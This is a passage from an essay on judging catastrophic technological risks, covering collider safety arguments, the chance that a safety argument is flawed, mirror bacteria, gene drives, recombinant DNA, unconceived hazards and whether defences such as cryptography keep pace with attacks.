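| Above about 1.5 nanometres | Black holes would have eaten white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. |

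The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which such black holes could both exist and threaten the Earth. Whenever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. They also did not need to know what happens inside a black hole, because its growth depends mostly on how it attracts matter from much further away, where physicists have tested the laws thoroughly.

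### A missing reaction

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers relied on the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which then fuses and releases energy. They treated the heavier lithium-7 as inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it too, producing more tritium. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call this a failure of the model, since the designers had a sound theory but left out a reaction. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high.

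The designers had estimated the yield of one bomb rather than calculated a physical bound. They could have calculated a bound by assuming that everything in the bomb released all the nuclear energy it contained. That figure would have been above 15 megatons, and the missing reaction could not have pushed the yield past it. But it would have been a poor guide to how far away the ships should wait, because bombs never burn all their fuel. Rescher's trade-off between detail and security applies to limits too, and people who want a useful limit are tempted to tighten it by leaving out whatever they believe doesn't happen.

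When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they allowed for much of what they didn't know by assuming that nitrogen reacts more readily than it does. The calculations that put the ceiling for superconductors near 30 kelvin considered only one mechanism, so they left open the possibility that another could exceed it.

A calculation can be wrong because it omits a process that nobody has discovered yet. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which was undiscovered when he first made it. The arguments from cosmic rays are less prone to this error, because a natural collision includes every process that occurs, whether or not physicists know of it. But they work only if the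 artificial event resembles the natural one in every relevant respect.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A report may conclude that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that this is really the chance of a disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. By the ordinary rules of probability,

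P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if there is one, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−7

The answer is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

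| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is a flaw | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million |

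Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller barely changes the overall estimate, but making a flaw a thousand times less likely brings it back close to the original figure. The third row uses the numbers from Ord and colleagues' own example.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers would escape retraction. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far more than the risk of two in a billion per year that the argument was meant to establish. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction shows that experts had missed something.

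The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. As Jaffe and colleagues insisted, an error in the proof that dangerous strangelets would already have destroyed the Moon would not mean that strangelets exist, and the other reasons to doubt their existence would remain. But if the flaw lies in accepted physics, whoever makes the estimate has to judge how dangerous the world would be under laws that nobody has formulated. Popper's problem then returns, because a physical bound removes the need to foresee a discovery only if no future discovery overturns the bound.

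The practical remedy is to add a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses, and Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Black holes made in a collider should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped the ones produced naturally. If both expectations were wrong, the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence of safety. There is danger only if all three arguments fail. They are not fully independent, since they draw on some of the same physics, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would understate the chance that all three fail.

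Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC's safety report did not settle the question. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of 6.5 billion, and that the report had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the report was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for being that sure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also treats the chance of a flawed assessment as the main part of any upper limit on the collider's risk. Physicists can fairly answer that 0.15 per cent is high for an event that requires several established theories to be wrong in a specific and unlucky way. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but someone who put the risk at one in a million would also have expected that.

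One might object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no known mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This reply works less well for an experiment that creates conditions never seen on Earth, because the risks of going ahead and holding back are not so evenly matched.

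### Showing that something is possible

People who assess a technology also want to know what it could do. Showing that no device can do something requires an argument that covers all devices, while showing that some device can do it takes only one example, though somebody has to supply that example.

The engineer Eric Drexler calls one way of supplying it exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet build, uses only physical laws that scientists already accept, and leaves wide margins for error. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903. He showed that the speed a rocket gains depends on the speed of its exhaust and on how much of its mass is fuel:

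speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

A rocket needs a total velocity change of about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit, including losses on the way up. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of up to about 4.5 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about eight times as much at launch as when its fuel has run out, which is difficult but plausible. Tsiolkovsky could not say in 1903 who would build such a rocket or when, and the first satellite went up 54 years later.

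Drexler used the method in the 1980s and 1990s to argue for molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where the design requires them. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in 2001 that such machines could not work. He argued that a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need more fingers than there was room for ("fat fingers"), and that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off ("sticky fingers").

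These objections would have set a physical limit if they had applied to every possible assembler. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes, which are molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins to instructions. Smalley responded that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that Drexler's machines were supposed to make. Smalley had ruled out only one type of assembler, but the example of ribosomes did not show that Drexler's machines could work without water, as he proposed. Exploratory engineering is weakest for devices like the assembler, which depends on thousands of chemical details, any of which might make it fail. Tsiolkovsky's rocket depended on only a few quantities, which he could calculate.

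Natural examples can prove that something is possible without anyone having a design for it. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but only for something like a bird. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy steadily, but it relies on the gravity of an enormous mass, and even its centre produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre. A power station that copied it would be useless, so fusion engineers have to reach much higher temperatures than the Sun's.

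In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further than either kind of example, holding that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. He argues that if some transformation remained impossible however much people knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so would itself be a law or follow from one.

Deutsch's principle gives a forecaster little to use. People know only the laws they have found so far, and those might rule out things that are possible or allow things that are not. The principle also relies on "the right knowledge", which is exactly what Popper thought nobody could anticipate, so it can't be used to predict when, or whether, anyone will find that knowledge. It applies to dangers as much as to benefits. If no law forbids a virus that kills most people, then someone with the right knowledge could make one, and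 someone with the right knowledge could presumably also make a defence. Which comes first depends on history, so it can't be worked out from the principle.

### What physics leaves open in biology and AI

The atmosphere calculation has a close counterpart in epidemiology. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average, just as a fire spreads if it gains more energy than it loses. Basic physics determines whether a reaction in nitrogen would spread, but not whether a virus would. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects a dozen or more others, while a slightly different virus might infect no one. The number depends on the shape of a few proteins, how people live and what immunity they have, and no law of nature keeps it below one.

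Limits on growth are just as unhelpful. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram divided every 20 minutes, and its descendants did the same, they would match the mass of the Earth after about 132 divisions, or 44 hours. Bacteria have never come close, because they run out of food and other organisms compete with them or eat them. A biologist who wants to know whether an altered microbe could spread has to study those obstacles, because the biologist knows in advance only that the microbe cannot outgrow its supplies.

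What has already occurred in nature is also a poor guide to how dangerous a designed virus could be. Collisions between iron nuclei at a given energy are much alike, so 10^47 of them are an excellent test of their safety, but viruses differ from one another. A modest viral genome of 10,000 letters has about 10^6,020 possible sequences, and only a vanishingly small share of them have ever arisen. Natural selection has also favoured viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person designing a weapon would look for something else.

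For AI, the best-known physical limit concerns energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt cannot erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so its limit is fifty million times lower. Those 20 watts are enough for human intelligence, and physics gives no reason to think that intelligence stops at the human level. The limit also leaves open what a system could work out with a given number of operations, which is what people who worry about AI want to know. Some of what it works out would be new knowledge. To get further, an adviser has to assume a particular capability and reason about its consequences.

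The formula for flawed arguments gives a much less certain result for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are contested and come from expert judgement, but are "very far from tiny". Suppose an argument puts the probability at 10 per cent. If the argument had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the correction would be negligible. But arguments about AI are much less secure than calculations about white dwarfs, and a fair-minded reader might give this one an even chance of being wrong. The overall probability could then be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent, depending on how likely the reader thinks a disaster would be if the argument were wrong, and no accepted law of nature narrows that range.

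## Judging a hazard on the assumption that a capability is built

An adviser who cannot find a useful physical limit can still ask what could happen if someone built a particular thing. The answer, "if X existed, Y could happen", is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. It requires only a description of X and enough present knowledge to work out what X would do.

A judgment about a hazard that assumes a particular capability is built applies to fewer cases than a physical bound, which holds for every design. An adviser who has studied one dangerous organism may have learned little about another.

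### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

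The forecaster in MacIntyre's story invented the wheel by describing it, but describing a mirror bacterium doesn't bring anyone closer to making one. People have had the concept since the nineteenth century and lack the engineering. The description is still enough to reason from, because chemical reactions work the same way in mirror image. A mirror bacterium alone in a flask of suitably reversed food would grow just like its ordinary counterpart, so biologists only have to work out how it would interact with ordinary life.

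The basic warning was in print as early as 1992, when a letter to *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks* to a workshop, predicted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". For a long time, enthusiasts took the same mismatch between mirror and normal life to mean that mirror life would be safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a contained system with no effect on other life. The Congressional Research Service (2025) records that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

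The biologist Kevin Esvelt began studying the danger at about that time. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too. In December 2024 both men were among the 38 scientists who published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

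Their argument has several steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others:

- **Viruses.** The viruses that kill most bacteria work by getting a bacterium to read their genes, which a mirror bacterium could not do. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in the group, called this resistance "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).
- **Food.** Many of the group had expected mirror bacteria to starve outside a laboratory, as another member, John Glass, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. They changed their minds because some nutrients have no handedness, ordinary bacteria can live on these alone, and many natural environments contain enough of them.
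- **Immunity.** Immune systems mostly recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that immune cells do before they display a protein to other cells, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. But these experiments used separate molecules, not a living cell.
- **Spread.** Bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to, mirror bacteria might multiply in many kinds of host and be carried almost anywhere. This step depends on the others and on a great deal of ecology.

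In *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction to the subject, Cooper and Sweere (2026) describe the outcome as a balance between births and deaths. A mirror bacterium would probably divide more slowly than its ordinary competitors because it could use less of the available food, but far fewer things would kill it. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere also compared a gain with a loss. Physicists could put numbers on both, but nobody can yet do so for a mirror bacterium in a pond.

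Adamala and colleagues gave no probability, but wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts could do irreversible harm. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few of the last steps before creating one. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

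### Who disagrees, and about what

Some critics dispute the claim that mirror bacteria would be dangerous if built. The biochemist David Perrin argues in the BBC Science Focus article *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (2026) that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, since they do not depend on handedness. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well.

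Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, support the ban but report evidence that partly favours Perrin. Some ordinary bacteria have outer capsules made with right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine based on one such capsule produced useful antibodies. The immune system therefore has some defence. However, these antibodies came from a part of the immune system that works without the protein-cutting step, and Imperiale and Casadevall would not want to rely on that part alone.

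How much this matters depends on how the body's defences combine. Cooper and Sweere explain that if they work in parallel, those still functioning could make up for the others, but if they work in series, one failure could disable a whole chain. They compare the danger to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system and kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more defences than either disorder removes. The comparison makes severe illness in an infected person plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects on oceans and forests.

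The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, mostly disputes how soon a mirror bacterium could be built and whether basic research should be restricted. In a *Nature* commentary, Zhu (2025) writes that his group needed nearly four years to make a single protein fragment, whereas a cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many not yet characterised. He thinks that restricting basic research because of such a distant possibility would be like banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. He also raises one doubt about how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be if it were built. Some of the sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in handedness than proteins and DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might alert the immune system more than separate mirror molecules do.

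Specialists discussed these questions at a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of the workshop, lists the participants' open questions, including whether mirror organisms would survive in nature, whether predators could eat them and how quickly an immune system would respond. One participant concluded that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. The dissent and the open questions justify a wide range of estimates for the harm, but not the confidence that mirror bacteria would be safe, which someone would need before making one.

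### How far off it is, and what official bodies have done

Adamala and colleagues put the capability "at least a decade away" and said it would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in *Think Global Health*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives the same range. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the estimate of at least a decade almost word for word. Much of this agreement probably goes back to one group's judgement.

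The estimate of how long it will take to create mirror bacteria also depends on whether anyone tries. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, know of nobody now trying, but think that a concerted effort with 500 million to 1 billion dollars might shorten the time needed. If their warning discourages funders, it will help make the forecast of a long wait come true.

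Official bodies have mostly accepted that mirror life would be dangerous if it were built. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings. Signatories at a conference in Asilomar, California, that February declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while the British research funding agency added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. WHO said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, which BBC Science Focus dates to March 2026, calls for a global forum to define red lines.

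These are statements and guidance, not laws. In July 2026 people were still considering a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA.

Zhu proposes waiting until somebody has assembled an ordinary living cell from its parts. He argues that making a mirror version would still be so much harder that governments would have time to act. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reply in effect that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment may be impossible after the first successful experiment. Zhu may be right about the gap between ordinary and mirror cells, but his proposal depends on predicting the timing of a technique that nobody has invented, which makes it more vulnerable to Popper's argument than the warning it is meant to replace.

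### Gene drives and recombinant DNA

Two older warnings show how such judgments can turn out. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Some natural genes do this, and in 2003 the biologist Austin Burt proposed building artificial ones to control pests. In 2013 Esvelt realised that CRISPR, a new tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, would make that much easier. He and his colleagues published the idea in July 2014 with a call for safeguards, before anyone had reported a working CRISPR drive in an animal. They hoped such drives might one day stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but a careless release could alter a wild species.

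The prediction needed little more than school genetics. Suppose that 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population carry the drive, that animals mate at random, that the drive always copies itself and that it does its carriers no harm. An offspring then lacks the drive only if it inherits an ordinary copy from both parents, so after n generations

share without the drive = 0.99^(2^n)

After eight generations this is about 0.08, so 92 per cent of the copies carry the drive. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at about 1 per cent. Anyone could have done this calculation without knowing how to build a drive.

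In March 2015, eight months after the warning, researchers in California reported a CRISPR drive in fruit flies that nearly all the offspring inherited. Later experiments weakened one assumption of the simple calculation by showing that cells sometimes repair the cut imperfectly. This leaves a copy of the gene that the drive can no longer cut, and such resistant copies can halt its spread. But in 2018 Esvelt and others calculated that the danger remained, since even drives that met with resistance could invade most connected wild populations after a small release. Esvelt concluded that he had been too relaxed about field trials of the basic design.

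The other warning concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten others called for a voluntary pause in some types of work, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar to decide how to resume it. They set precautions for each type of experiment according to how dangerous they guessed it was. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, their guidelines influenced American regulation and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

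Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant bacteria, but that alone proves little because the precautions may have helped. Better evidence comes from tests of the individual steps toward an epidemic. When volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it survived poorly in their guts. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot, so many of the feared genes would not have worked in bacteria.

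| Case | What people knew | What they assumed | What later knowledge changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Bacteria can carry foreign genes, and some viruses cause tumours in animals. | The altered bacteria would survive in people, and their new genes would do harm there. | Tests found both unlikely for the usual strain, and regulators relaxed the rules. |
| Gene drives, 2014 | Natural drives spread through populations, and CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place. | A drive would copy itself nearly every time, and designers could keep resistance rare. | Drives worked within months. Resistance was common, but models still predicted wide spread. |
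| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Mirror molecules resist digestion, and some nutrients have no handedness. | Whole cells would behave as separate molecules suggest, and could compete outdoors. | Evidence about food had already overturned the belief that they would starve. The questions about immunity and ecology remain open. |

The participants at Asilomar could describe exactly the bacteria they feared, but none of them had conceived of interrupted genes. Even a conditional judgment can therefore be wrong because of an undiscovered fact, which in this case made the danger smaller. The same could happen with mirror life. Imperiale and Casadevall note that biologists cannot grow most microbes in the laboratory, and that if mirror microbes already lived unnoticed among them, the rest of life might be able to cope with new ones. They stress that there is no evidence for this.

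The history of Asilomar also weakens Zhu's analogy with insulin. Scientists paused some cloning experiments, but bacteria were still producing human insulin by 1978, so a short, narrow pause did little lasting damage. Zhu's objection is fair against restrictions such as a twenty-year ban on all cloning, which would have done more.

### What makes such a judgment sound

The adviser must be able to describe X in existing concepts, and in enough detail to draw conclusions from the description. "A bacterium with every molecule reversed" is detailed enough, whereas "a dangerous new organism" assumes the danger and gives nobody a way to work out how the organism would do harm. Likewise, an adviser can infer much more about an AI system that finds flaws in banking software faster than banks can repair them than about one described only as more intelligent than people.

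The steps from X to the harm should also rest on science that people have tested, preferably for other reasons. Chemists, for example, had studied how mirror proteins behave in the body because they wanted better drugs. Popper would have demanded that the judgment be open to refutation, and if no one can safely build X, testing the underlying science is the only way to try to refute it. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to estimate how mirror bacteria would fare on ordinary ones. If the ordinary bacteria grew much worse than expected, the case for alarm would be weaker.

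The conclusion should be a range because each step in the path adds uncertainty, and experts may agree about viruses but disagree about forests. Adamala and colleagues gave a range in words, from serious local harm to a global disaster. A numerical range would be easier to criticise, but a single figure such as "40 per cent" would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

Finally, the adviser should assess the chance that anyone will build X separately, because it depends on different evidence. Suppose that careful study has put the chance of a catastrophe, if somebody makes and releases a certain organism, between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance that somebody does so by 2050 might be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and are not estimates for mirror life.)

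chance of catastrophe by 2050 = chance of release by 2050 × chance of catastrophe if released

| | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if released | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Release by 2050 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 100 |

The conditional probability is known to within a factor of 2, but the product is uncertain by a factor of 100. More biological research would hardly narrow that range. If experiments fixed the conditional probability at exactly 0.45, the product would still range from 0.0045 to 0.225, a factor of 50. An adviser who reports only the product therefore hides the conditional probability, which is the well-supported part of the judgment.

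Some decisions do not require an estimate of how likely a capability is to be built. A laboratory deciding whether to make mirror bacteria controls that outcome, so its scientists need to consider only the harm the bacteria could do if made, the chance of an escape, and the benefits. The benefits appear to be small, since chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria. People who disagree about when mirror bacteria could be made can therefore agree that nobody should make them.

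Restricting earlier and more useful research is harder to justify. It could deprive patients of new drugs, and its benefit depends on how much it lowers the chance that somebody eventually builds the organism. Ellington compared the warning to banning the transistor because of cybercrime thirty years later. His comparison is a good objection to broad restrictions on mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues do not want either, but not to refusing to take the last steps. A very wide range of probabilities can settle a decision if every value in it supports the same action. Even a chance of 0.003 would justify a precaution with few drawbacks against a global catastrophe.

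### Where an AI system could help now

AI systems could already help check the path from X to the harm. In the tests on unseen research, the best models did fairly well at choosing between approaches that somebody had described. A model with that skill might help a committee choose which experiment would be most informative about a disputed step, though none of those tests concerned hazards. It could also check a calculation like the one for gene drives and rerun it with different assumptions, which is easy compared with the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

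*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current AI models are limited in predicting how mirror components behave, because there is little mirror data to train them on. Simulations based on physics do not need that data. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* describes simulations in which antibiotics bound less well to the mirror images of the molecules they normally attack. Researchers can check such a result without any mirror organism, because an ordinary drug should bind to a mirrored target exactly as the mirrored drug binds to the ordinary target, and chemists can measure the second. An AI system could help plan and run many such simulations, but researchers would need the measurements to trust its answer.

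An AI system's estimate of when somebody will build X deserves less trust, because models have done poorly at predicting whether scientific advances would occur. It might do better with narrower questions, such as whether American, European or British agencies will, by the end of 2030, bring mirror biology under their rules for research with dangerous uses. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks human forecasters that question. AI systems have matched professional forecasters on prewritten questions that were resolved within months, but nobody has a comparable record for events decades away. Cuéllar and colleagues and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* both suggest that AI may speed up work on mirror life, so a system that forecast its arrival would also have to forecast what later AI systems will be able to do.

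## Hazard judgments that depend on knowledge nobody has yet

Biologists could assess mirror bacteria before anyone made them because somebody had already described them. An agency that funds research usually has to consider more broadly whether anything in a programme could lead to a catastrophe. The agency has no description to assess, since the dangerous result may be one that nobody has thought of.

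### Declaring a whole programme safe

The claim that a research programme contains no catastrophic result covers everything the programme might find. Occasionally a physical limit or a natural precedent can support such a claim. For example, cosmic rays have already produced vast numbers of the collisions that particle colliders create. Without such evidence, a review committee has to list the ways the programme could do harm and rule them out one by one. If the list omits a real hazard, the committee will wrongly conclude that the programme is safe.

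The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly worked from incomplete lists of possible explanations. His main evidence for this "problem of unconceived alternatives" came from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and carry a parent's traits to the child. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material, although the evidence of the time fitted that idea about equally well. Francis Galton and August Weismann did think of it, but overlooked other possibilities. If able scientists kept missing alternatives that later generations accepted, today's scientists are probably missing some too. They cannot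 find the missing alternatives by introspection, because an incomplete list looks complete to the person who wrote it.

Philosophers who think that current theories are mostly true have offered several replies. Anjan Chakravartty pointed out in 2008 that new theories often keep the parts of old ones that were responsible for their success. Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of the 1860s are a poor guide to the present. In the same year Ludwig Fahrbach observed that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work had taken place since 1950, and that the most successful theories had been stable since then. Stanford has answered that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because peer review and expensive projects reward researchers for staying close to accepted ideas.

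These replies give a review committee only limited help. Chakravartty's point supports relying on physical bounds, since Carnot's limit on engines still held after physicists abandoned his theory of heat. But a result can be dangerous without overturning any theory. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors, during the decades Fahrbach describes as stable, astonished physicists but did not change quantum mechanics. So even if Fahrbach is right about the stability of theories, a committee could still misjudge the hazards of a research programme.

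In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus deadly even to mice that should have been protected against it. Later that year, two other Australian scientists argued that specialists could have predicted the finding from published work. A danger that a committee has not thought of may therefore be obvious to someone in a neighbouring field. Wider consultation would catch some of these dangers, and so might an AI system that has processed far more papers than any committee member has read, but neither can establish that nothing is missing.

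A committee can at least estimate how many hazards its list leaves out. Suppose two teams independently list the ways a programme could cause harm. One lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it apparently found about half of all the hazards, and its 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together the teams have named 25, which leaves about 5 that neither has named. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed.

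The estimate assumes that a team is as likely to think of one hazard as another. But a hazard that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other too, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Two copies of the same AI model would be particularly bad teams, because they would tend to miss the same hazards, and their lists would overlap so much that almost nothing would seem to be missing.

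### Whether defences will keep up

Deutsch was optimistic because he thought new knowledge also supplies defences. A committee that relies on this has to weigh undiscovered dangers against undiscovered defences, and Popper's argument applies to both.

The comparison is uncertain even when people can describe both the attack and the defence. Suppose specialists expect a certain kind of attack to become possible in 15 years and a defence against it in 10, each with a typical error of 6 years. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the defenders' five-year lead has a typical error of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 years, which leaves about a 28 per cent chance that the attack comes first.

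Some features of the balance are easier to predict. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attackers often gain at first and the defenders later. In a toy model of how this can happen, a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, and attackers can use a flaw only if the defenders have missed it.

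| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number that only the attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools for everyone make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. This prediction is conditional, and one condition is that the program has no flaws beyond the 100. If somebody discovers a new type of flaw, the defenders have to start again.

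Cryptographers faced this problem in 2026. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents produced more than three million lines of machine-checked proof to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). Such proofs can eliminate a large class of programming errors, but not a weakness in the mathematics that a cipher relies on. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over the internet, depends on an unproved assumption that certain operations are easier to do than to undo, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

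The two companies recommend moving to "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic (2026) states that these rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. That judgment is well supported for known weaknesses, but it cannot cover undiscovered ones. Researchers using an Anthropic model had already found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July. The attack affects no system in use, but it shows that newer defences can also have undiscovered weaknesses.

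A defence can also work and still come too late. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the US National Security Agency has revealed that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. American and British authorities aim to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, but the new standards will not protect a message intercepted in 2026.

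A few defences depend much less on what the danger turns out to be. An air filter traps particles according to their size and motion, so it works as well against an airborne virus that nobody has described as against a familiar one. It would not help against a disease that spreads through water, but a committee can know that without knowing anything about the disease's genes.

### The urn and the record of past safety

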